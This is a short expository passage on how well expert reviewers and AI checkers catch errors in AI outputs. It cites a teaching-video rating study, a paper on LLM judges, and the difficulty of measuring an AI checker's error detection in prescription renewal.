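Experts can also miss a checker's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of three AI agents that together rated teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that AI ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and the criteria are clear. It notes that expert ratings are still the standard for judging the AI in safety assessment and mental health.

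A company that uses AI to renew prescriptions would want to know what share of the system's real errors its AI checker catches. That share is as hard to measure as a doctor's detection rate, because real errors are rare and errors planted as a test may be easier to catch.
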